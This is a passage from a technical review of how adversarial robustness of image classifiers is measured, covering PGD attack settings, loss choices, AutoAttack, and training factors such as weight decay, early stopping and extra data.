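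Suppose a pixel value starts in the middle of its allowed range and the best adversarial example has it at the edge. With steps of epsilon/10, as in the MART test, the value must take ten more steps toward the edge than away from it, so at most 5 of 20 steps can go the wrong way. With steps of epsilon/4, as in Mądry and colleagues' test, it needs only four more, so up to 8 of 20 can go the wrong way.

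Wu and colleagues report that the step size of 0.003 in earlier papers was less effective than their 0.007, but they do not say by how much. They trained their own WRN-34-10 with the original TRADES setting, and it scores 54.2%, about two points below the 56.4% for TRADES in Cheng and colleagues' table. Because they trained this network separately and used a different learning-rate schedule, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the step size.

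Larger steps can also be worse, because an attack that overshoots cannot settle on the best point. Croce and Hein compared steps of epsilon/10, epsilon/4 and 2 epsilon on 43 networks, with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous step over into the next. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. Steps of epsilon/4 with momentum gave the lowest accuracy most often. At a limit of 8/255, epsilon/4 is 2/255, the step size Mądry and colleagues used. Steps of 2 epsilon, which can move a pixel value across its whole allowed range at once, made the attack much weaker on most networks. They made it strongest on a few networks that appear to mask their gradients, where Croce and Hein think the attack works as a kind of informed random search.

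In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) report that they tested many networks over a year and found that the usual combination, a fixed step of around epsilon/10 with the cross-entropy loss, was never the best choice. They usually begin with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step separately for each pixel value, and a step size of 0.1, which is more than three times the limit. They cut the step size to 0.01 halfway through and to 0.001 after three quarters of the steps, so that the attack first explores the allowed range and then refines the result. They still recommend tuning these values for each network. AutoAttack avoids this manual tuning by adjusting its step size automatically.

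### Restarts

Restarts matter when an image has adversarial examples that an attack reaches only from some starting points. Suppose that 3% of the test images are of this kind, and that a single run succeeds on each of them with probability 0.1. One run finds a tenth of them, so measured accuracy falls by 0.3 points. If the runs are independent, ten runs find

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

of them, and accuracy falls by about 2 points. Fifty runs find nearly all of them. But if a single run succeeds with a probability of only 0.001, ten runs find 1% of these images and even 1,000 runs find only 63%. A comparison of one run with ten can therefore suggest that restarts hardly matter when many adversarial examples remain.

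Mądry and colleagues varied steps and restarts separately, but on MNIST handwritten digits with a limit of 0.3 rather than on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 93.2% after a single run of 40 steps and 91.8% after a single run of 100 steps. With 20 runs, the figures were 90.4% and 89.3%. The restarts lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points and the extra steps by 1.1 to 1.4. The restarts also required more computation, since 20 runs of 40 steps take 800 gradient computations per image and one run of 100 steps takes 100.

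The same paper contains the best-known argument that restarts should not matter much. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few example images and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. They concluded that an attacker using only gradients is unlikely to find points with much higher loss than PGD finds, though they allowed that isolated exceptions might exist.

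This does not conflict with the falls in accuracy, because a small difference in loss is enough to change the predicted class when an image lies close to a boundary between classes. A handful of images is also likely to miss a rare problem. If 3% of the test images have adversarial examples that are hard to reach, a random sample of five images contains none of them 86% of the time.

The most striking CIFAR-10 figure for restarts comes from the pre-trained network, whose accuracy was 57.2% under a single run of 100 steps and 52.9% in the outside check with 1,000 restarts. That check covered only 1,000 test images, so the 4.3-point drop reflects both the restarts and the choice of images. On a random subset of that size, the single-run attack would give anything from about 54% to 60%, so the restarts could account for as little as 1 point or as much as 7. Croce and Hein later measured 54.9%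 for this network with AutoAttack on the whole test set, which suggests that the 1,000 images were somewhat harder than average. Running both attacks on the same images would have separated the two effects.

Restarts can also make the step size less important. On one adversarially trained network under 100-step PGD, step sizes of 2/255 and 8/255 gave accuracies 0.6 points apart with 10 restarts and 0.2 points apart with 50. Going from 10 to 50 restarts lowered both accuracies by about two points, a larger effect than changing the step size.

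### Three attack losses

A classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest. Write z₁, z₂ and so on for the logits and z_y for that of the correct class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The three common attack losses are

cross-entropy = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

C and W = −z_y + max over i ≠ y of zᵢ

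DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) )

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and the third-highest logit. Croce and Hein introduced the last one, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. It is the C and W loss divided by the spread of the top three logits. It therefore has the same sign as the C and W loss, and it lies between −1 and 0 when the prediction is right.

The difference between them is easiest to see when all the logits grow by the same factor. In this example with three classes, the first logit belongs to the correct class.

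| Logits | Prediction | Cross-entropy | C and W | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 1 | right | 0.33 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 50, 40, 10 | right | 0.00005 | −10 | −0.25 |
| 4, 5, 1 | wrong | 1.33 | 1 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the logits by ten changes no prediction, for this image or any altered version of it, so the network's true robust accuracy stays the same. But the cross-entropy falls almost to zero, the C and W loss is multiplied by ten, and DLR does not change. Adding a constant to every logit leaves all three losses unchanged.

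### How large logits defeat a cross-entropy attack

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

∇ₓ cross-entropy = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

When the network is very confident in the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so each term is also close to 0. In exact arithmetic this would not matter, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, but computers store numbers with limited precision. If the correct logit is 12 above each of the others, each wrong class has a probability of about 0.000006, which the usual 32-bit format can store. If all the logits are ten times as large, the gap is 120 and the probability is about 10⁻⁵², which is too small for that format and is stored as zero. The gradient then becomes exactly zero, and PGD has no direction in which to move.

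Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss on 1,000 test images at a limit of 0.031, and repeated the attack after dividing the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The network classifies 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. In their full evaluation, its accuracy was 79.7% under an attack with the cross-entropy loss and 41.2% under one with a DLR loss.

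The C and W loss does not have the same weakness in practice, because larger logits also make its gradient larger and the attack can still use the gradient's sign. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat this loss as well, so they designed one that does not depend on scale. None of the three losses helps much if the network's output jumps abruptly, since the gradient is then uninformative.

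Croce and Hein compared all three losses on the 43 networks. For PGD with momentum and steps of epsilon/4, the fixed-step version that most often did best, average accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with C and W, and 50.47% with DLR. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered the average by about 4.4 points. Nine of the 43 networks classify MNIST digits and three classify images from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, which have more classes, so these averages are not typical CIFAR-10 scores.

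C&W and DLR give almost the same results on average, but their results on single networks differ. Across all the PGD versions and AutoAttack's self-adjusting one, C&W left up to 21 points more accuracy than DLR on one network, and never more than 5 points less. Most researchers test one network at a time, so the 21-point gap matters more to them than the average, and they can avoid choosing by running both attacks.

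### Aiming at one wrong class at a time

An attack with the C and W loss targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, which can lead it away from the only class that could overtake the correct one. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with an input that is a single number and can move left or right. Moving right raises the logit of class 1, which never overtakes the correct class, while moving left raises the logit of class 2, which does. A run therefore fails if it starts on the right and succeeds if it starts on the left. If each side is equally likely, at least one of two runs succeeds with a probability of 75%. In a less favourable version of the example, that probability is only 25%.

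Their remedy, MultiTargeted, replaces the loss with −z_y + z_t, where t is one chosen wrong class, and runs the attack separately for each of CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes. If the logits are linear functions of the image within the limit, so is the difference between any two of them, and gradient steps reach its highest allowed value from any starting point. Nine runs, one per wrong class, are then certain to find an adversarial example if one exists, because one exists exactly when at least one of the nine differences can become positive. The C and W loss is the largest of the nine differences, and gradient ascent on the largest of several linear functions can stop at a local maximum that is not the highest.

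Gowal and colleagues tested this on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Ordinary PGD with two runs succeeded on 96.2% of the inputs that had an adversarial example, but on only 92.4% of those where just one wrong class could be reached. MultiTargeted always succeeded. A more robust network tends to have fewer reachable wrong classes, so ordinary PGD becomes less reliable as defences improve.

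Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are nearly linear around the test images. The table compares attacks on the networks released by Mądry's and Zhang's groups. "Tuned" means that Gowal and colleagues tried several optimisers, step sizes and losses and kept the most successful combination.

| Attack | Mądry and colleagues' network, limit 8/255 | TRADES network, limit 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure on the network's own challenge page | 45.21% (20 steps, 10 restarts) | 56.53% (1,000 steps) |
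| Tuned PGD | 45.18% (20 steps, 10 restarts) | 54.05% (50 steps, 20 restarts) |
| Tuned PGD, 1,000 steps, 180 restarts | 44.51% | 53.70% |
| MultiTargeted, 1,000 steps, 20 restarts for each of 9 classes | 44.05% | 53.07% |

For the TRADES network, 20 runs of 50 steps left accuracy 2.5 points lower than one run of 1,000 steps, although both attacks need the same number of gradient computations. Restarts, step size, optimiser and loss may all have contributed, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Increasing the computation 180-fold lowered accuracy by only another 0.35 points. MultiTargeted then lowered it by a further 0.63 points with no additional computation.

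Gowal and colleagues also found that accuracy under ordinary PGD levelled off as they added restarts on all four CIFAR-10 networks they examined. MultiTargeted with one restart per class reduced accuracy further than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts. This is consistent with a single PGD run having only a minute chance of success, in which case changing the loss helps more than adding runs. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger for the same number of gradient computations, leaving 88.21% accuracy against 88.43% for MultiTargeted. That network is less linear, so more starting points per loss help more than additional losses.

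Croce and Hein made a similar comparison on a larger scale with the DLR loss. They attacked each network without a target, using five restarts, and with a target, using a separate run for each of the nine wrong classes. On each of 24 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, accuracy was lower under the targeted attack. The median difference was 2.7 points, with a range of 0.5 to 12.5.

MMA is the defence whose low PGD figure raised doubts in Cheng and colleagues' table. It scores 4.2 points above Mądry and colleagues' network when the attack is run without targets (50.3% against 46.0%), but 2.5 points below it when the attack uses targets (41.7% against 44.3%). The two attacks use the same loss apart from the choice of target, the same number of steps per run and the same rule for the step size.

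### Rounded limits, subsets and labels

Some papers set the limit at 0.031 or 0.03 instead of the usual 8/255, a difference that looks like rounding. On the 0 to 255 scale, 0.03 is 7.65. If accuracy falls by about 5 points per unit on that scale, as it does on average for Mądry and colleagues' network, a limit of 0.03 raises measured accuracy by about 1.8 points, compared with half a point for 0.031. These estimates are rough, since accuracy may fall faster or more slowly near 8, but 1.8 points is enough to reverse the order of two neighbouring defences.

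The rounding would matter more if the attacker had to save the altered image as an ordinary file with whole-number pixel values. Both 0.031 and 0.03 would then allow a change of only 7, one less than the usual 8. The attacks in these papers use fractional values, so this larger error does not affect their published figures.

A subset of the test images can show which of two attacks is stronger, but it is a poor basis for comparing a network with one that another group tested on all 10,000 images. Croce and Hein plotted their comparison of step sizes for 1,000 images, which is reasonable because they ran every attack on the same images. If a second attack succeeds on every image that the first did and on 30 more of the 1,000, the difference is 3.0 points with a standard error of about 0.5, a third of the standard error of the accuracy itself. Croce and Hein note that some of the published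 figures in their own comparison come from subsets.

The names of attacks can also cause confusion. Gowal and colleagues write FGSM with a superscript for PGD with that number of steps, so their 1,000-step attack on the TRADES network has the name of a single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues use "CW+" for a version of their "CW" attack that requires a more confident error. On MNIST, both use 40 steps, and accuracy is 94.0% under CW and 93.9% under CW+. On CIFAR-10, their CW attack uses 30 steps and their strongest PGD attack uses 20, so the one-point difference between the two results reflects more than the change of loss. A label such as "PGD+" likewise doesn't specify the steps, step size, restarts or loss.

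### Why no single correction works

For an adversarially trained network, the choice of loss and target generally matters most once an attack has about 20 steps of a sensible size. More steps then change little, but restarts can still lower accuracy by a few points, especially if the loss is poorly chosen. For a network that masks its gradients, the loss can matter more than all the other attack settings combined, as the fall from 79.7% to 41.2% shows.

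Subtracting the usual effect of a weak attack from every figure obtained with one doesn't work, because the effect varies too much between networks. Croce and Hein attacked 24 networks with and without targets, and the median difference was 2.7 points. Subtracting that from each untargeted result would correct many of them fairly well, but it would leave MMA's figure almost 6 points too high and the worst one nearly 10 points too high.

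The right correction varies even among networks that one group trained with one method. Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer Wide ResNets of different widths with TRADES and varied λ, the weight TRADES gives to robustness relative to clean accuracy. They then attacked each network in several ways, including with FAB (last column), which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

| Network | PGD-20 | C and W | FAB |
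|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1, λ = 6 | 47.92% | 44.95% | 44.31% |
| WRN-34-5, λ = 12 | 55.56% | 53.28% | 52.55% |
| WRN-34-10, λ = 6 | 54.23% | 54.02% | 52.68% |
| WRN-34-10, λ = 18 | 56.29% | 54.57% | 54.06% |

Results under the other attacks cannot be worked out from those under PGD-20. Switching from PGD-20 to C and W lowers accuracy by 3.0 points for the narrowest network and by 0.2 points for the widest one with the same λ. The WRN-34-5 is 1.3 points ahead of the WRN-34-10 with λ = 6 under PGD-20, but 0.7 points behind it under C and W. Raising λ from 6 to 18 on the WRN-34-10 adds 2.1 points under PGD-20, 1.4 under FAB and 0.5 under C and W.

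The settings also interact, so adding up separate corrections for steps, restarts and loss would count some adversarial examples twice. A targeted attack may succeed immediately on an image for which ordinary PGD needs 50 restarts. On the two groups' challenge pages, the TRADES network is 11.3 points ahead of Mądry and colleagues' network. When Gowal and colleagues combined their strongest attacks, the lead shrank to 9.0 points, because the TRADES figure fell by 3.5 points and the other by only 1.2. They could measure this only because both groups had released their weights.

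## Experiments that change only the training: network size, data, tuning and stopping point

When two networks face the same attack, any difference in their scores comes from how their developers built and trained them. Besides the named defence, the networks may differ in size, training images, tuning and when training stopped. Controlled experiments show that each of these can affect the score as much as the defence does.

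### The networks behind the name "Wide ResNet"

Well-known results come from Wide ResNets of very different sizes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives parameter counts for the last three networks below. The other counts follow from the 36.5 million that Zagoruyko and Komodakis report for WRN-28-10.

| Network | Parameters | Used with |
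|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 500,000 extra photographs (2019) |
| WRN-34-10 | about 46 million | adversarial training, TRADES, MART, CAT |
| WRN-34-20 | about 185 million | adversarial training with early stopping (2020) |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | TRADES and generated images (2023) |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | TRADES and generated images (2024) |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | TRADES and generated images (2024) |

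A deeper network can have fewer parameters. WRN-82-8 is more than twice as deep as WRN-34-20 but has fewer than half as many parameters. WRN-34-15 has about 104 million parameters. The label WRN-32-10 probably means WRN-34-10, since no whole number of blocks per group gives a depth of 32.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of width on their 34-layer networks. They trained three networks for each combination of width and λ, the weight on robustness. For adversarial training, they used a generalised version in which λ = 1 gives the original method. The figures are average accuracies under PGD-20.

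| Method | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, λ = 1 | 47.99% | 50.87% | 50.12% |
| Adversarial training, λ = 2 | 47.44% | 54.10% | 55.78% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
| TRADES, λ = 18 | 47.02% | 55.43% | 56.43% |

Doubling the width from 5 to 10 gains nothing at the usual settings (λ = 1 for adversarial training and λ = 6 for TRADES). At the larger values of λ, it gains 1.7 points with adversarial training and 1.0 with TRADES.

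Wu and colleagues explain this by noting that a robust prediction must be both correct and unchanged under every allowed perturbation. They call the share of images whose prediction never changes, right or wrong, perturbation stability. With TRADES at λ = 6, increasing width from 1 to 10 raises clean accuracy from 76.3% to 84.9% but lowers stability from 69.3% to 67.3%. The wider network's gain in robustness comes from classifying more images correctly, and is partly offset because its predictions are easier to change. A larger λ raises stability again.

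Tuning λ also reduces TRADES's lead over adversarial training on WRN-34-10, from 4.1 points at the usual λ to less than 0.7 when each method has its best λ. A defender of TRADES could object that adversarial training with λ = 2 is no longer Mądry and colleagues' method, and that TRADES introduced the idea of adjusting this balance. Whether the choice of λ counts as part of the method or as tuning is partly a matter of definition.

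Tuning λ on a wide network is slow. Wu and colleagues needed 32 hours on one graphics card to train each WRN-34-10, so trying six values of λ took 192 hours. Earlier researchers had tuned λ on the much smaller ResNet-18 and used the same value for wide networks.

### Weight decay and other details of training

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, collected the settings behind 21 published versions of adversarial training. Training ran for 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the training images), with batch sizes of 32 to 256 images per update. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update to discourage overfitting, took three different values.

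They then trained WRN-34-10 with ordinary adversarial training and changed one setting at a time. Their baseline used a weight decay of 0.0005, a batch size of 128 and the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

| Change from the baseline | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Weight decay of 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
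| Weight decay of 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| Adam optimiser | 81.00% | 52.54% | 46.52% |
| Batch size of 512 | 86.29% | 50.17% | not given |
| Batch size of 512, learning rate four times as high | 86.47% | 55.49% | not given |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 86.09% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
| Training attack cut short, as in FAT | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% |

Reducing weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 lowers accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD-10 and 5.8 under AutoAttack, but clean accuracy barely changes, so someone who chose weight decay by clean accuracy would miss the loss. Networks with less weight decay also overfit sooner, so Pang and colleagues repeated the experiment and lowered the learning rate before overfitting began. The networks with less weight decay were still less robust, so earlier overfitting does not fully explain the difference.

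Weight decay is another reason to doubt MMA's low rank in Cheng and colleagues' table. Pang and colleagues list a weight decay of 0.0002 for MMA and 0.0005 for CAT. In ordinary adversarial training, the higher value raises accuracy under PGD-10 by 4.5 points. The comparison was therefore unequal, but we can't simply subtract 4.5 points from CAT's lead, because MMA may respond differently to weight decay.

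Settings also interact. Under PGD-10, the wider WRN-34-20 scores 0.7 points below WRN-34-10 with a weight decay of 0.0002, but 1.0 point above it with 0.0005. An experiment on width could therefore find that a wider network is more or less robust depending on the weight decay, a setting that many readers would skip.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), by Gowal and others, covers many of the same settings. According to Pang and colleagues, it also examines training-data quality and weight averaging, in which the final network's weights are a running average of the weights during training. Wu and colleagues attribute the greater robustness of its networks to practical techniques of this kind.

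### The best and the last checkpoint

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' training and measured robust accuracy throughout. Under 10-step PGD, it peaked at 56.8% shortly after the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although robustness on the training images was still improving. They call this robust overfitting. Ordinary training rarely has this problem, so many developers had kept the last checkpoint.

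TRADES also loses accuracy under attack when training runs too long. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code, this accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%. Zhang and colleagues had published 56.6% for TRADES, and Pang and colleagues found that the TRADES code stops training at epoch 76, one epoch after the learning rate drops. The published TRADES result therefore included early stopping, while Mądry and colleagues' baseline did not.

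Rice and colleagues next applied early stopping to ordinary adversarial training. The resulting model scored 57.7% under the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, one percentage point above TRADES. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping alone can match almost all the gains of newer methods. They describe their network as a WRN-28-10 and say that TRADES used the same one, but other papers, including Zhang and colleagues' own, report a WRN-34-10 for TRADES. If those papers are right, adversarial training did slightly better than TRADES with a smaller network.

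The conclusion is still too strong. Pang and colleagues point out that TRADES already stopped early, and that Rice and colleagues' network was more robust than Mądry and colleagues' even at the end of training. Early stopping cannot explain either fact. Rice and colleagues also used a weight decay of 0.0005, compared with 0.0002 in both TRADES and Mądry and colleagues' paper.

Choosing the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images gives an unfair advantage, since those images should play no part in training decisions. Rice and colleagues measured this advantage by training a ResNet-18 and choosing a checkpoint using 1,000 training images they had set aside. That checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on them. This 0.2-point difference is far smaller than the 8.2-point gap between the best and last checkpoints in their main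 experiment.

### What separates two published networks

It is hard to credit a network's score to the method used to train it. The released TRADES network from Zhang and colleagues and the released adversarially trained network from Rice and colleagues score almost the same under AutoAttack, at 53.08% and 53.42%. The networks are named for their different training losses, but they also differ in at least seven other ways.

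| Setting | TRADES network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WRN-34-10 | WRN-34-20 |
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Learning rate drops | epoch 75 | epochs 100 and 150 |
| Stopping point | fixed, at epoch 76 | most robust checkpoint |
| Starting point of the training attack | Gaussian noise | uniform noise within the limit |
| Batch normalisation during that attack | stored averages | averages of the current batch |
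| Limit in the AutoAttack test | 0.031 | 8/255 |

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network using their average and spread. Pang and colleagues found that using stored averages raised the clean accuracy of WRN-34-10 by 1.3 points and lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3 points.

They also trained every combination of the two methods, two networks and two weight decay values. The results below all use a limit of 8/255 and averages of the current batch.

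| Network | Weight decay | Adversarial training | TRADES | Lead of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.2 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.6 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 49.03% | 51.18% | 2.2 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 53.26% | 54.22% | 1.0 |

TRADES leads in every row, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. The larger weight decay adds 2.9 to 4.2 points, and the wider network adds 0.2 to 1.1. The released networks are level because weight decay and width offset the advantage of the TRADES loss. A reader who knew only the two published scores would conclude that the methods are equally good.

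TRADES's lead depends on the other settings, so no single number can measure how much it contributes. That lead would shrink further if adversarial training could also use a larger λ, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

### Extra photographs

Most defences train on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 more from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Most images in that collection fit none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each class and one for "none of these", and took the 50,000 images that scored highest for each class. Their method, robust self-training, uses a classifier's guesses in place of human labels for the added images.

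Rice and colleagues used the same images with ordinary adversarial training on ResNet-18. The best checkpoint reached 59.8%, compared with 53.3% without the extra images. This 6.5-point gain is about three times the largest lead of TRADES over adversarial training in Pang and colleagues' experiments. But accuracy varied widely between epochs, averaging 52.9% over the last five with a range of plus or minus 4.3 points, so the extra images helped greatly at some checkpoints and hardly at all at others.

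Extra data can also matter more than network size. In Wu and colleagues' tests with AutoAttack, their variant of TRADES scored 54.73% on WRN-34-10 without extra images and 60.02% on the smaller WRN-28-10 with them. In a table that mixes the two kinds of result, a method's rank depends partly on whether it had extra images, so RobustBench marks the networks that used extra data.

### Generated images and training compute

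Researchers can also generate training images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) did this with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Their WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Generated images change the effect of early stopping. Wang, Pang and colleagues found that the best checkpoint came around epoch 87 of 400 when they trained without generated images. When they added 20 million, it came at the end of training, and stopping early gained little. An early-stopping experiment on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would therefore give misleading results for a network trained with 20 million generated ones.

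Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far this approach can go, using 238 training runs. They kept nearly all of Wang, Pang and colleagues' training recipe, including the TRADES loss, but varied the network size (eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters), the number of generated images (5 to 100 million) and the quality of those images (seven levels). They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when these match.

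For images of perfect quality, their main fit for the loss L on attacked test images is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows, but the last one stays. With a fixed amount of computation, the lowest loss comes from increasing N and D at about the same rate. Ten times the computation then reduces the first two terms by about a quarter, and halving them takes about 370 times as much.

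To turn the loss into an accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L

Accuracy here is measured under a 40-step PGD attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, and is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack. If N and D grow without limit, L approaches 0.48 and accuracy approaches 89.8%. With the best generator used, which has an FID of 1.65, these limits are about 0.56 and 84%.

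All their fits imply that Wang, Pang and colleagues' network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. They tested this by using the same computation to train a WRN-82-8, which has less than a third of the parameters, on more images. It scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more than the larger network. Their best network, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples (300 million different generated images, some of them repeated, plus CIFAR-10 photographs), reached 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. Another network, trained only on generated images, still scored 71.7%.

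All these networks still use the TRADES defence, whose original network scored 53.08% under AutoAttack. The gap of more than 20 points comes from a network with eight times as many parameters, hundreds of millions of images, a larger weight decay, label smoothing, weight averaging, a smooth activation function and a different learning-rate schedule. If the developers had given this combination a new name, it would have looked like a breakthrough in method in a table of defences.

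The predicted ceiling is less certain than these results. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as their best network needed, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. A second formula, which fits their runs about equally well, has a constant term of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the ceiling at about 87% by the same conversion. All the networks were Wide ResNets trained with one recipe, and a better architecture or training algorithm could have a different limit.

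### Attacked images that no longer show their class

A ceiling below 100% might mean that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

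On average, the people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images that the network got wrong, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. If the people would also have been right about the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling of 89.8%.

The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. In others, the attack had blurred or distorted the object until it showed no clear class.

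These results cast doubt on the assumption that changes within the 8/255 limit preserve the true label. If about 7% of the attacked images no longer show their class, the benchmark counts as errors some answers that most people would also give. The problem grows as defences improve, because attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people than attacks on ordinary ones.

The test was small, and the raters belonged to the team whose theory it tested. They were also unsure of many photographs before any attack. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered ones. Such errors would account for three or four of the 9.5 points they lost in total. The close match with the predicted ceiling may therefore be partly coincidence.

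When Bartoldson and colleagues leave out the invalid images, their network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The higher figure can't be compared with other networks' scores, because all 727 excluded images are ones this network misclassified. A fair test would apply the same check to attacks on every network in the ranking.

### What a fair ablation needs

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to measure its effect. To credit a gain to a new defence, researchers need to train the old and new defences with the same network and images, choose checkpoints by the same rule, and run the same strong attacks on both.

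These experiments also need to match the amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues count one TRADES update with a 10-step attack as equivalent to 27 forward passes through the network, and an update in standard adversarial training as about 23. Training with TRADES can therefore take about a sixth more computation for the same number of epochs.

Identical settings may suit one defence better than the other, so tuning both with the same number of trials is fairer. Pang and colleagues warn that comparing released networks can underrate a good method whose developers chose poor settings. Tuning needs separate validation images, which CIFAR-10 does not provide. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues (2019) set aside 10,000 training images for validation, ten times as many as Rice and colleagues did.

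Each defence also needs several training runs with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the images. Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with TRADES five times and found a standard deviation of only 0.10 points under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues report ranges of up to 0.8 points under PGD for the same type of network. If single runs have a standard deviation s, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of

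s · √(2/n)

If the standard deviation between runs is s = 0.4 points, the standard error of the difference between two defences is 0.57 points with one run of each and 0.25 points with five. A one-point lead is therefore weak evidence after one run of each, but strong evidence after five.

In Wu and colleagues' results at λ = 6, the width-5 network leads the width-10 network by 0.27 points. If their ranges are standard deviations, the standard error of this difference is about 0.24, so the lead is too small to show that the narrower network is better. At λ = 18, the wider network has a clear lead of 1.0 point, with a standard error of about 0.12.

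Such an experiment is feasible, but it takes about three weeks on one graphics card. Testing three values of weight decay for each of two defences takes six runs, and training each defence at its best value with five new seeds takes ten more. At 32 hours per WRN-34-10, the 16 runs take 512 hours. Tuning on a smaller network would save most of the time spent on the first six runs, but the best settings may change with network size. Wu and colleagues found that the best λ for TRADES doubles from 9 at width 1 to 18 at width 10.

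## Re-testing many published models with one attack

Retraining every defence under matched conditions takes weeks of computation, but many researchers publish the weights of their trained networks, so anyone can run the same attack on all of them. The scores still reflect differences in architecture, data and tuning, but not in the attack. Croce and Hein did this in 2020 with AutoAttack, which they designed to work without adjusting its settings for each network. They present it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

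AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, and one uses no gradients.

### A step size that adjusts itself

The best fixed step size for PGD differs between networks, and the attack continues in the same way whether or not it is making progress. Croce and Hein replaced it with Auto-PGD (APGD), in which the user sets only the number of steps. One update is

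zₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign( ∇ₓL(xₖ) ) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

where η is the current step size and Π returns the image to the allowed range, as before. The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move, which is the momentum.

The step size starts at twice epsilon, or 16/255 at the usual limit, so a pixel value can cross its whole range at once. At certain checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve it. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps, and the intervals then shrink by 3% of the total each time until they reach a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

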